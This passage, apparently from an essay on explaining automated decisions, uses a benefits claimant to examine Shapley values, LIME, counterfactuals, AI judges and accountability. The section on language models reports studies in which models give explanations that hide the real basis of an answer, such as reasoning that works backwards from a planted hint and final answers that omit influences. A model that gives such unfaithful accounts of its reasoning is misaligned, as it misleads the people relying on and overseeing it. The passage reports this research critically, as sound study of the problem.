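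For a claimant with both, the two names raise the expected score from 0.825 to 0.87 if they come first, and lower it from 0.915 to 0.87 if they come after her electricity use. These effects, +0.045 and −0.045, average to zero, so the names get no credit and her electricity use gets all of it. Yet with two names on her bill, she would have scored 0.87 however much electricity she used. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such results to the usual choice of v, not to Shapley's formula, and proposes a different v.

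Entries that tend to occur together cause another problem. People with two names on a bill often also share deliveries, so one model may rely mainly on the bill and an equally accurate one mainly on the deliveries. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, with features this closely related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. It reports that the top-ranked feature changed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. If the agency retrained its model, the main reason given in Ms A's case could change even if nothing in her life had changed.

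### A straight line near one point

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces another method, LIME. The program makes up similar people by altering Ms A's entries and runs the model on each of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few entries, counting the people most like Ms A the most. It presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

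Suppose Ms A uses 300 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, and near that level every extra 10 kilowatt-hours raises her score by about 0.02. A straight line with that slope describes the model well for people much like her. But at 400 kilowatt-hours the line gives 0.87 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.07, which can't be a probability, so the model's real curve must flatten out before then. The curve may also be nearly flat for a claimant who uses 100 kilowatt-hours, in which case LIME would give electricity almost no weight in explaining his score.

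Babic and colleagues call such an explanation an after-the-fact rationalisation, partly because the next applicant would get different weights. That is too harsh when the line fits well, because the explanation then correctly describes how the score responds to small changes in this person's file. It still doesn't describe how the model computed the score, and two quite different models can have the same slope at one point.

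Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model's curve bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful straight line. They suggest estimating how well the line fits and showing that estimate to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the weights depend partly on which made-up people the program happens to draw.

LIME can nevertheless show that a model is relying on bad evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier would probably fail on posts from elsewhere,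 and nobody could have seen that from its accuracy alone.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. The agency could write to Ms A, "You would have kept the single rate if you had used 50 kilowatt-hours less electricity a month." This is true, because her score changes by 0.02 for every 10 kilowatt-hours and would have been about 0.77. The explanation is easy to understand, and the agency can find it by rerunning the model.

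But it has no bearing on whether the cut was right, because the rule is about who lives with Ms A, and her electricity use is at most a sign of that. She could turn down the heating and get money she isn't entitled to if she lives with a partner, or sit in the cold to recover money the agency should never have stopped if she doesn't.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish two uses for counterfactual explanations. Recourse means helping someone get a better decision next time, and contestability means giving her grounds to demand that the institution revoke its decision. They distinguish both from justification, which for them concerns whether an institution may use the model at all.

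Recourse and contestability usually require different counterfactuals. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji but would have hired him with one more year of experience, and would also have hired him if he were white. The first fact helps him plan, and the second gives him grounds for a complaint. An employer who is free to choose which one to send him will send the first. Huang and Grote discuss this danger as "explanation hacking".

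To rule out discrimination, Kenji would also have to check combinations of features. A model might reject a nonwhite woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of her own race. With ten features that shouldn't count, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible changes to check, even if each feature has only one alternative.

Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. She would discover the mistake if the bank told her what ratio would have been low enough, since her true ratio already is. But the bank might give her a different counterfactual that is equally true and might not reveal the mistake. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

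Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people put their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. The institution would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Ms A could ask what her score would have been with one name on the bill. She couldn't ask what it would have been if the model had taken into account that the other name was her lodger's, because the model has no input for lodgers. A good caseworker would notice this omission, which may be her best objection.

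### Models that people can read

The agency could avoid approximations by using a model simple enough to read. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan formula that adds 0.5 times the applicant's recent defaults and subtracts 0.2 times their income and 0.3 times their credit history, each presumably on a suitable scale. The bank refuses anyone whose total is too high. A clerk can calculate the total on paper, and the weights she reads are those that produced the result.

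The agency's two-entry model is also readable. Anyone can see that a second adult always adds 1.2 to the total, whether he is a husband, a brother or a lodger. A breakdown of one claimant's score wouldn't show that the model treats all three the same. Because the model is readable, Ms A can challenge that weight directly, although, as with the red sports cars, being able to read the weight doesn't make it fair.

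Such models are hard to build for some kinds of data. Babic and colleagues explain that a simple model can match a complex one only if a few quantities capture most of what matters in the data. Those quantities are difficult to find in text and images, so an equally good simple model may not exist. Even a model with a simple form can be hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even by inspecting each weight.

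Ms A's agency has less of an excuse, because bills and bank accounts fit into a table with a few dozen columns. The agency might lose little accuracy by switching to a short formula, since the seven-feature formula did about as well as COMPAS, but it would have to test this on its own files. If it also wanted to use inspectors' written notes, a short formula probably wouldn't be enough.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

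A large language model can read those notes and write its reasons in ordinary sentences, which makes it look more like an official than a formula. But those sentences may not describe what the model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that such models learn their own strategies in training, and that developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

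*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum. Another used 6 + 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's reply described the method taught in school: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9.

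That reply justifies 95, since anyone can check that its steps lead to the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model's output was 95. This hardly matters for a sum, because the steps are enough to establish the result. But nobody can confirm that Ms A has a partner by working through a letter that claims her bills and deliveries point to one, so it matters more whether the letter also conceals the deciding factor.

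*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model asked to explain an answer performs a new computation, which starts from the answer it has already given. Nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever produced the answer.

Many models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps seem more promising as explanations because they can influence the answer. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and an analysis of its internal workings revealed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from 4. The steps therefore gave no independent support for 4, unlike the carrying method, which was at least a sound argument for 95.

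### Planting a hint

Examining a model's internals is laborious, so most tests of faithfulness use only its inputs and outputs. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this approach with the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report", which a model judges to be a sign of generosity. Researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed". If the model's judgement changes, a faithful explanation of the new judgement should mention that word.

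Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a larger version of this test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Repeat the question with a hint that favours one of the wrong options, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

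The faithfulness rate is the proportion of cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed its answer. Young used six types of hint devised by Yanda Chen and colleagues. He reports that in 2025 they found a rate of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. In most cases, then, the reasoning gave other grounds for an answer that the hint had changed. The shoppers who denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings would have failed the same test.

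Young's own rates are much higher. He tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference to it.

This is weak evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young thinks the rise was probably due to his more explicit hints, his broader criterion for an acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model by the company. The criterion alone makes a large difference. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three ways of judging to the same 10,276 cases and got rates of 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent.

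Differences between hints may be more informative, since the models and judge were the same for each hint. The reasoning acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but a professor's opinion in only 53.9 per cent and the model's own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. A benefits file is likely to contain influences like the last two, such as an inspector's opinion or the result of a previous review.

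Young also searched for keywords in the chain of thought and, separately, in the final answer that a user reads. About 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A keyword search is cruder than the main test, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If the agency copied only the final answer into its letter, Ms A would usually not learn of the influence, even when the model had mentioned it in its chain of thought.

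These tests can make models look worse than they are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models may give different answers to an identical question, so some of the changes may be chance. Young reduced this risk by choosing the least random setting. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness, but argues that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. *What Would Falsify It?* notes that if an explanation leaves out the hint, the computation behind it may not have used the hint, or may have used it without the explanation mentioning it. Reading more transcripts can't show which of these happened.

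Models' explanations can also be unfaithful when the prompt contains no hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites a study by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two lines of reasoning must then be a rationalisation.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, as it might in a long calculation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction about it would change, and larger models succeeded more often. Neither result guarantees much about Ms A's file. The file is short enough for a model to reach an answer without writing out its reasoning, and a successful edit shows only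 one change that would have altered the prediction.

### A right reason and useful advice

Agencies can also decide cases by a fixed set of rules and use a language model only to write the letter. The letter then has to describe the rules correctly, not the model's workings. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including American rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing.

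In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Google's Gemma-4-12B wrote that the family's assets were too high, which is true, and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, the agency would still refuse it because of the home.

The letter is an internal justification, because the rule and the family's assets entail the refusal. A justification needs only one sufficient ground, but useful advice has to address all of them. Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, and nothing else, could reverse the decision. An explanation that cites one reason meets this condition only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason for the refusal. If Ms A lived with a partner and her income was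 also over the limit, a letter that mentioned only the partner would justify the cut, but she still wouldn't get the money after he moved out.

Among 17,859 explanations that cited at least one complete reason for a refusal that had several, 37 per cent would have left the person still refused after acting on them. The most capable models gave explanations that would have reversed the decision in 92 to 99 per cent of such refusals, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for the smallest models. But when there were four or more independent reasons, the most capable models averaged only 84 per cent. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct didn't catch the failures. Three language models used as judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations one of the top two marks for correctness, whether or not acting on them would have worked.

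Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the scores of all 14 models that had scored below 90 per cent. Without access to the rules, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. This is a reason not to have a language model write letters about a system whose rules it hasn't been given.

Even these figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if *some* change to the facts it cites would work, even if the explanation doesn't suggest that change. When Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models to state exactly what the person should change, their advice worked as written in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases. The rates also come from artificial combinations of facts, not real applicants. Another language model extracted the reasons from each explanation, though a human check of 200 mostly confirmed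 its results.

For some people there is no useful advice. In 86 per cent of the possible public-housing refusals with several reasons, facts the applicant couldn't reasonably be told to change were enough on their own for a refusal. A letter to such an applicant can fully justify the refusal, but it should also warn them that selling their house won't help.

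## Whether the stated reasons must be the ones that decided

Suppose Ms A's agency replaces its scoring model with a large language model that reads her whole file, decides whether to cut her payment, and writes the letter. She does live with a partner. The letter cites the rule, the lease with his name on it, and what the couple told the housing office. All of this is true and supports the cut. But the model would have cut her payment even without the lease or the statement, because her electricity use resembles that of couples in old files.

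The letter justifies the cut, but its reasons aren't what produced the verdict. Some philosophers and lawyers think that Ms A has nothing left to complain about. Others think that a verdict has to rest on the right kind of reasons, and that current AI can't meet this requirement. Most of them write about AI judges, but their arguments also apply to the agency in her case.

### Judging the opinion by itself

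In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Volokh imagines software that regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions. He argues that if it were also safe from hacking, people should in principle accept it as a judge, even if its opinions don't come from human judgement. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes this as a legal version of the Turing test, which a computer passes if people can't tell its conversation from a person's. Volokh said in a lecture that it becomes hard to defend preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

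He chose his words carefully. As Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, points out, Volokh wants the AI judge to articulate reasons that support its decision, and deliberately avoids asking it to explain why it reached that decision. His argument is roughly this:

1. A verdict is acceptable if the reasons offered for it are as good as those people accept from human judges.
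2. People can tell how good the reasons are by reading the opinion.
3. Software may one day write opinions at least as good as human ones.
4. If it does, its verdicts will be acceptable, whatever produced them.

Some theories of law make this conclusion hard to avoid. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, argues that textualists, who want judges to apply a statute's words as written, have to welcome machine judges. If a judge's only job is to find out what the words mean, the job should presumably go to whoever or whatever does it most accurately. Kieffaber imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them.

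The philosopher Scott Robbins also separates the decision from whoever made it, arguing that people should ask for an explanation of the decision and not of the doctor or algorithm behind it. Babic and colleagues present their account as a way of doing that. But Robbins argues that if people already know which considerations may count towards a decision, they don't need machine learning to make it.

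Babic and colleagues reply that a law school might know that only college grades and admission test scores should count, without knowing which combination of them best identifies the most talented students. A model could find that combination. This answers Robbins but leaves a gap in what the school can tell a rejected applicant. It can name two respectable considerations, but the weights that led to her rejection come from correlations in old student files.

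### What appeal courts leave out

Babic and colleagues point to American appeal courts to support the idea that good reasons are enough. An appeal judge normally accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. Even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor, she reviews the reasons he gave. There are often several good legal arguments for the same result, and the trial judge may not know what really led him to his decision.

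In a footnote they accept, as an extreme exception, that evidence of the trial judge taking a bribe would be relevant. This is hard to reconcile with their general claim, because a bribed judge can write an excellent opinion. His verdict is flawed because he would have ruled for whoever paid him, whatever the evidence. Ms A's model took no bribe, but its verdict was just as independent of what her lease said.

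Courts also deal with judges' motives before anyone writes an opinion. In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the head of a coal company had spent $3 million helping to elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. That court then voted, by a margin of one, to overturn a $50 million verdict against the company. The US Supreme Court held that the risk of bias was serious enough that the judge should have stood aside, without deciding whether he was actually biased.

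So an appeal court can ignore a judge's motives partly because other rules are supposed to have excluded the worst ones. It also usually accepts his view of which witnesses were credible, which would make little sense if he hadn't listened to them. The comparison therefore supports after-the-fact justification less than it first seems to, because appeal courts rely on safeguards on how judges reach verdicts, even though they don't investigate the basis of each one.

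### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi uses two imaginary judges to argue that good reasons in the opinion are not enough. The first is based on Daniel Dennett's imaginary Martians, who are so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. They see only particles on Wall Street, not brokers or bids, yet they can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes such a Martian a judge. It calculates what the court's printer would have printed if a human judge had heard the case, and issues that as its ruling.

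The other judge is a syntax monster. In its world, statistical patterns in existing texts determine every text anyone will write. The monster uses those patterns, including the ones in the parties' documents, to predict the human judge's opinion word for word.

Suppose a Martian and a monster each rule that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If they were candid, the Martian would describe an arrangement of particles, and the monster would describe how regularly certain patterns of characters occur in certain texts. Neither answer would be the right kind, because Tom wants to know what makes it right that he should pay. The printed opinion does contain a legal argument, but that argument isn't why the Martian or the monster ruled against him. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably laugh and keep his money.

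The same complaint doesn't arise in every job. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, since she also works from causes and correlations. An editor could print the monster's prediction of what a critic would write about a new novel, because in Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view the basis of a review doesn't matter. (Readers who assumed that the critic had read the novel might disagree.)

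His argument against AI judges then runs:

1. A judge's verdict should rest at least partly on normative reasons, such as a rule, a precedent or some other legal value.
2. AI systems that learn from data decide on the basis of correlations, which are not normative reasons.
3. So such systems shouldn't be judges, even if their opinions match a good judge's word for word.

He sets the standard low on purpose. The reasons don't have to be good. A judge who applies a rule mechanically meets the standard, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer. The argument also doesn't assume that machines make mistakes, lack consciousness or are impossible to understand.

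### How much a normative basis is worth

The standard may be too low to serve its purpose. In a footnote, Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that even a tyrant who decides by whim meets it. An official who cut Ms A's payment because he disliked her would presumably meet it too. The monster would fail, although it reproduced exactly what a good judge would have decided and most claimants would prefer it to the tyrant or the official.

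He has a better argument about cases with no single right answer. Suppose Ms A's boyfriend keeps his own flat and stays with her four nights a week. A competent writer could produce a respectable opinion for either side, so the opinion against her can't fully explain why she lost. He argues that a verdict in such a case is right partly because it came from a process that people could defend beforehand, and that a process based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on correlations.

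An example from Babic and colleagues supports him, though they use it for a different purpose. Fifty Black patients in their twenties and in good health and 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health are waiting for kidneys, and an algorithm puts all the white patients first. They find this hard to justify, but suggest that somebody might defend it if the positions had been drawn at random. (They doubt that a lottery is normally a proper way to allocate organs.)

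That defence works only if there really was a random draw. A fair draw would put all the white patients first about once in 10²⁹ tries, so the Black patients would have good reason to doubt that one took place. Whenever a result is justified by saying that a fair process produced it, the justification depends partly on a claim about how the decision was actually made.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are a problem for his view, since jurors give no reasons and may not agree on any. He considers the answer that jurors decide questions of fact, for which correlations are suitable grounds, and accepts that, if so, an AI juror might be unobjectionable. He also has no objection to breathalysers, because the device only takes a measurement and the demand comes from the law. Both points help Ms A's agency. Whether a man sleeps at her flat four nights a week is a question of fact, so the agency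 could use a model to answer it, provided that the rule determined the consequence.

### Whether correlations exclude reasons

One of Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own examples counts against the claim that AI verdicts contain nothing normative. A website wants software to flag posts that break its rule against hate speech. In one design, the model learns from people's judgements about whether posts contain hate speech, and an if-then rule flags those that do. In the other, it learns directly from judgements about whether posts break the rule. He cites research by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, who found that people are more lenient when asked whether a post breaks a rule than when asked whether it has the feature the rule prohibits. The second design therefore predicts human verdicts better.

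He thinks both designs merely predict what a human moderator would flag. But the first also applies a rule. If following a rule mechanically is enough for a human judge, it is unclear why the if-then step isn't enough for software. He could reply that even a bored clerk treats the rule as a reason, while software doesn't. That may be true, but treating a rule as a reason requires more than following it mechanically, and he would have to say what the clerk has that the software lacks.

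It is harder to say whether a model that learned everything from correlations can follow rules. The thought experiments can't settle this, because in them the Martian and the monster only predict by stipulation. With a real model, researchers have to examine how it works. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned from statistical patterns in text, but researchers who traced how it adds found that it had learned a piece of arithmetic. Another model might learn from thousands of judgments to check whether a claimant has a partner and then whether an exception applies, but a well-written opinion wouldn't show whether it had learned to do this.

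People often object that human judges run on neurons, which don't operate on reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that this confuses two levels of description. Neural activity corresponds to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and the reasoning that emerges from it corresponds to an algorithm's statistics. He adds that most philosophers think reasoning can't be reduced to neural activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to what happens in the circuits.

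He is right about neurons and circuits. But he assumes that nothing like reasoning can in turn emerge from the statistics, and that is what the two sides disagree about. His point about reduction is weaker. A standard argument against reducing thoughts to neural activity is that physically different systems could have the same thought. But physically different systems can also run the same algorithm, whether they are different chips or a clerk working on paper. Hilary Putnam, who made this argument famous in the 1960s, used computer programs as his model.

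Ebrahimi Afrouzi also says that the objection proves too much, because it would leave human verdicts without reasons as well. It would if a causal explanation always ruled out an explanation in terms of reasons. But the human judges in the Martian's world obey the laws of physics, and he still contrasts their reasons with the Martian's particles. By the same standard, the fact that a model runs on correlations doesn't settle whether it has reasons.

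### Reasoning that comes before the answer

Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that the reasons in an AI judge's opinion have nothing to do with the actual basis for its decision. That may be true of reasons the model writes after it has decided. It is less plausible when the model writes out its reasoning first, since that reasoning can influence the decision.

The agency could test this by editing the reasoning. Suppose the model wrote that the lease names a partner, that the couple told the housing office about their relationship, and that Ms A therefore isn't entitled to the single rate. The agency could change the first two steps to say that the man is her lodger, and let the model continue from there. If it leaves her payment alone, the original steps probably helped to produce the verdict. If it still cuts her payment, they may not have affected the verdict.

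The stated reason may also have been one of two sufficient grounds. If her income was over the limit as well, removing the partner from the input would not change the decision, even if the model had relied on both facts. To detect this, the agency would have to remove each ground separately and then both together.

Reasoning that influences the answer can still leave out something important, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Suppose an inspector has written in the file that Ms A is "the type who lies", and this leads the model to look only for evidence against her. Every step it writes could be true and affect the verdict without any of them mentioning the remark. If one of those steps is the rule, the verdict seems to meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's low standard, since something normative influenced it. He would answer that even such reasoning is ultimately a matter of correlations,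 which brings back the dispute about levels. However that dispute is settled, Ms A would still not know about the remark.

### A silent tool and one that argues

Some defenders of after-the-fact justification would let one model decide and use a second to generate an argument for the result. The second would be trained on the relevant subject matter, including moral philosophy. In their medical example, a doctor is inclined to recommend chemotherapy to a man with late-stage cancer, but a model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. If she learned only that, she might well ignore the recommendation. The second model's argument is that chemotherapy would spoil his enjoyment of food, and that he sees little point in living without the meals he shares with his community. His background was in her notes, but she had overlooked what it meant for the choice. The argument corrects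 her mistake even though it doesn't describe how the first model reached its recommendation.

A critic could say that all the support comes from the first model's reliability, so the argument adds nothing. To test this, suppose one tool answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99 per cent of the time but gives no reasons, while another is right 80 per cent of the time and gives an argument for each answer. If they disagree about whether Ms A lives with a partner, it seems obvious that the agency should trust the one that gives no reasons.

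If the tools make their mistakes independently, then in 1,000 cases the silent tool will be right and the other wrong in 990 × 0.20 = 198, and the reverse will happen in 10 × 0.80 = 8. The silent tool is therefore right in 198 of the 206 cases where they disagree, or 96 per cent.

Suppose an official reads the arguments in those 206 cases. Assume for simplicity that the argument is sound in the 8 cases where the second tool is right and bogus in the other 198. If she accepts 90 per cent of the sound arguments and 30 per cent of the bogus ones, about 7 sound arguments and 59 bogus ones will convince her. An argument that convinces her then has only an 11 per cent chance of being sound, so she should still trust the silent tool. But if she accepts only 1 per cent of the bogus arguments, about 7 sound ones and 2 bogus ones will convince her. The chance rises to 78 per cent, and she should overrule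 the silent tool.

A reader can therefore be right to accept an argument over the verdict of a much more reliable tool, but with these figures the reader has to be about 25 times as likely to accept a sound argument as a bogus one. That is realistic if, for example, the second tool's argument is that the man at Ms A's address is a lodger and it cites the housing register, because the official can look him up. It is much less realistic if the argument is that the household's general pattern of life suggests a couple.

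### Bogus arguments

The danger is that fluent arguments will convince people who should have rejected them. A model that must defend every output will produce an argument whether the output is right or wrong, so the existence of an argument is no evidence that the output is right. Volokh's competition has a similar weakness, since a skilled writer can make a bad argument persuasive.

In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts a sort of arms race in which judges use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. But cynicism alone wouldn't help the official. If she became half as likely to accept any argument, she would accept 45 per cent of sound arguments and 15 per cent of bogus ones. An argument that convinced her would still have only an 11 per cent chance of being sound.

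Defenders of the second model reply that the risk of being misled doesn't make a sound argument any less sound. They would also make the first model as reliable as possible, so that there were fewer wrong outputs to defend. And people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at producing a sound one themselves, which is why scientists have peer review. The defenders add that any defence of a wrong answer must contain some mistake of fact or reasoning for an expert to find.

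This last claim is true of deductive arguments but not of inductive ones. Suppose the second model writes that Ms A has two names on her bills, shared deliveries and high electricity use, so she probably lives with a partner. If the man is her lodger, the conclusion is false, even though each premise is true and the inference is reasonable given those premises. The official could check every sentence without finding a mistake, because the argument leaves out the fact that he is a lodger.

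The comparison with peer review also assumes that the reader has expertise and time. An official who must approve forty letters in a morning may have neither. Ebrahimi Afrouzi expects overworked human judges to be tempted to approve whatever an AI judge has written. He also argues that if they did review every case afresh, the AI would be redundant. The claim about redundancy is too strong, since checking an argument is often much quicker than finding one, as with mathematical proofs. Babic and colleagues don't think that agencies should automate justifications at all, because the facts in training data can't determine which ethical principle should take priority.

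### When the basis matters

The basis matters least when people can check the whole argument and are free to reject it. The cancer patient can ask himself whether he would give up the chance of a few more years for the sake of his meals. If he would, he has his own reason for choosing palliative care, and it makes little difference how the first model arrived at it. Similarly, it makes little difference how a machine-checked proof was found. Even Ms A wouldn't be entitled to the money merely because the model had looked at her electricity use, if she agrees that she lives with a partner and that the rule excludes her.

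Discrimination is different, because the complaint is about the basis for the decision. Suppose the agency's model counts a boyfriend as living with a foreign-born claimant if he stays at least three nights a week, but with a native-born claimant only if he stays at least five. If two women's boyfriends each stay four nights, the foreign-born woman loses her money and the native-born woman keeps hers. The agency gives each of them a reason that is plausible by itself. It writes to the first that four nights is most of the week, and to the second that a man with his own flat lives in that flat.

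Defenders of after-the-fact justification say that an auditor could discover the inconsistency by comparing the letters, without examining the model's internals. They add that examining the internals may not reveal unfair treatment, since nationality can influence the model through a name or an address. Both points are fair, but the auditor would be comparing the letters to find the basis for the different verdicts. The model writing the letters could also cite a different true fact each time, which would hide the pattern and leave the auditor to compare the verdicts themselves.

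They have a stronger reply if an official makes the final decision. Suppose she ignores the model's double standard and applies a four-night rule to everyone. Her verdicts are then based on her own rule, and the model's bias does no harm. This holds only if she really decides and doesn't just sign whatever the model recommends.

Pretexts do damage beyond the single verdict. Babic and colleagues value justifications partly as a check on power, because a decision-maker who has to state a reason gives other people something to criticise. A false reason misdirects that criticism. If managers cut payments to meet a savings target while the letters give leases as the reason, claimants will spend their appeals arguing about leases and nobody will question the target. The American Secretary of Commerce's false reason for the census question had a similar effect.

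The real basis of a decision also matters for later decisions. Babic and colleagues observe that people want to know each other's motives so that they can decide whom to trust in future, whereas machines are just useful or not. But whether Ms A's model is useful depends on what it responds to. Its verdict about her happened to be right, but the same pattern may cause a man who lives alone with an old electric heater to lose his money, and nobody could have learned that from her letter about the lease. As Peters argued, a person who gives a false reason may start to live up to it, but a letter doesn't usually change the model that made the decision.

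In Kieffaber's imaginary country, Judge.AI also gives advisory opinions, which partly solves this problem. Ms A could ask it whether she would keep the single rate if her boyfriend stayed four nights a week. If the same system were to decide her case later, without being updated first, she could probably rely on the answer even if the reasons given for it were invented. But she couldn't rely on those reasons to work out what would happen if he stayed three nights or gave up his flat, so she would have to ask again each time her plans changed.

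## What an accountable answer would contain

Even if Ms A questioned a system like Judge.AI every time her plans changed, she might still have nobody who answers to her for its verdicts. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) quotes the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to answer to a forum. In Ms A's case the agency is the actor, and the forum could be an appeal tribunal. The tribunal would judge the cut by the rule about the single rate and could order the agency to pay her back.

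If either the right standard or the power to order payment is missing, the rest may be of little use. The software ran as designed, so a tribunal that could only ask whether it did would have to dismiss her appeal. If the tribunal applied the right rule but could only make recommendations, it might agree with her and still leave her short of money.

Software can supply much of the material for an answer. The agency can look up which records the model used, rerun it without the second adult at her address, and have a language model draft the letter. It could also let the software reverse some cuts automatically. But a fine or a reprimand has no effect on a program, and only people at the agency can decide that 0.80 was the wrong threshold or that nobody should lose money without a visit. So the agency has to give the answer, whoever or whatever drafts it.

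This is harder when a contractor built the model. Loi and colleagues hold that a system's designers should have the same goals as the people who answer for its use. If the contractor designed the model to catch as many undeclared partners as possible, but the agency assures the tribunal that it takes just as much care to avoid wrongful cuts, the agency's account doesn't match the model's design.

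### Why institutions might owe people an answer

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential defence of a right to explanation in 2022. She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to plan around an institution's rules and contest its decisions. Huang and Grote discuss her example of Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skill service jobs. Employers that used a personality test rejected him, which led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his illness hadn't affected his work, but a rejected applicant can't use such reports until he knows the test counted against him.

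Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that institutions owe explanations to the whole political community, including people who have never had a decision go against them. His subject is power, by which he means being able to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Software can concentrate it. The head of the company that makes COMPAS could tell its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness, and that could affect decisions about bail in dozens of American jurisdictions. Lazar's argument runs roughly like this:

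1. Except in extreme cases, people may exercise power over others only within set limits, by fair procedures and with proper authority.
2. The community that sets those limits has to be able to find out whether the powerful are keeping to them.
3. It can't find out unless the powerful explain their decisions, including the software they rely on.
4. So the powerful owe the community such explanations.

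To support the second step, he imagines a state that uses its power only for good ends, but whose citizens can't discover whether it follows the rules. They therefore couldn't hold it to any limit.

An inspector's published report on the agency might provide what this argument requires without telling Ms A anything about her own case. But Lazar also thinks fair procedure requires that people who face an adverse decision be able to see the evidence and reasons for it and defend themselves. He thinks his argument complements Vredenburgh's.

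### The case against a general right

Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would help people check decisions for fairness, pursue their own goals, and notice harm to society at large. But a right needs reasons strong enough to justify the burden it puts on others. Taylor thinks a satisfactory explanation of an automated decision must identify difference makers, meaning facts without which the decision would have gone another way. She argues that these are often difficult or impossible to extract from opaque systems, and recommends judging such systems by their outcomes.

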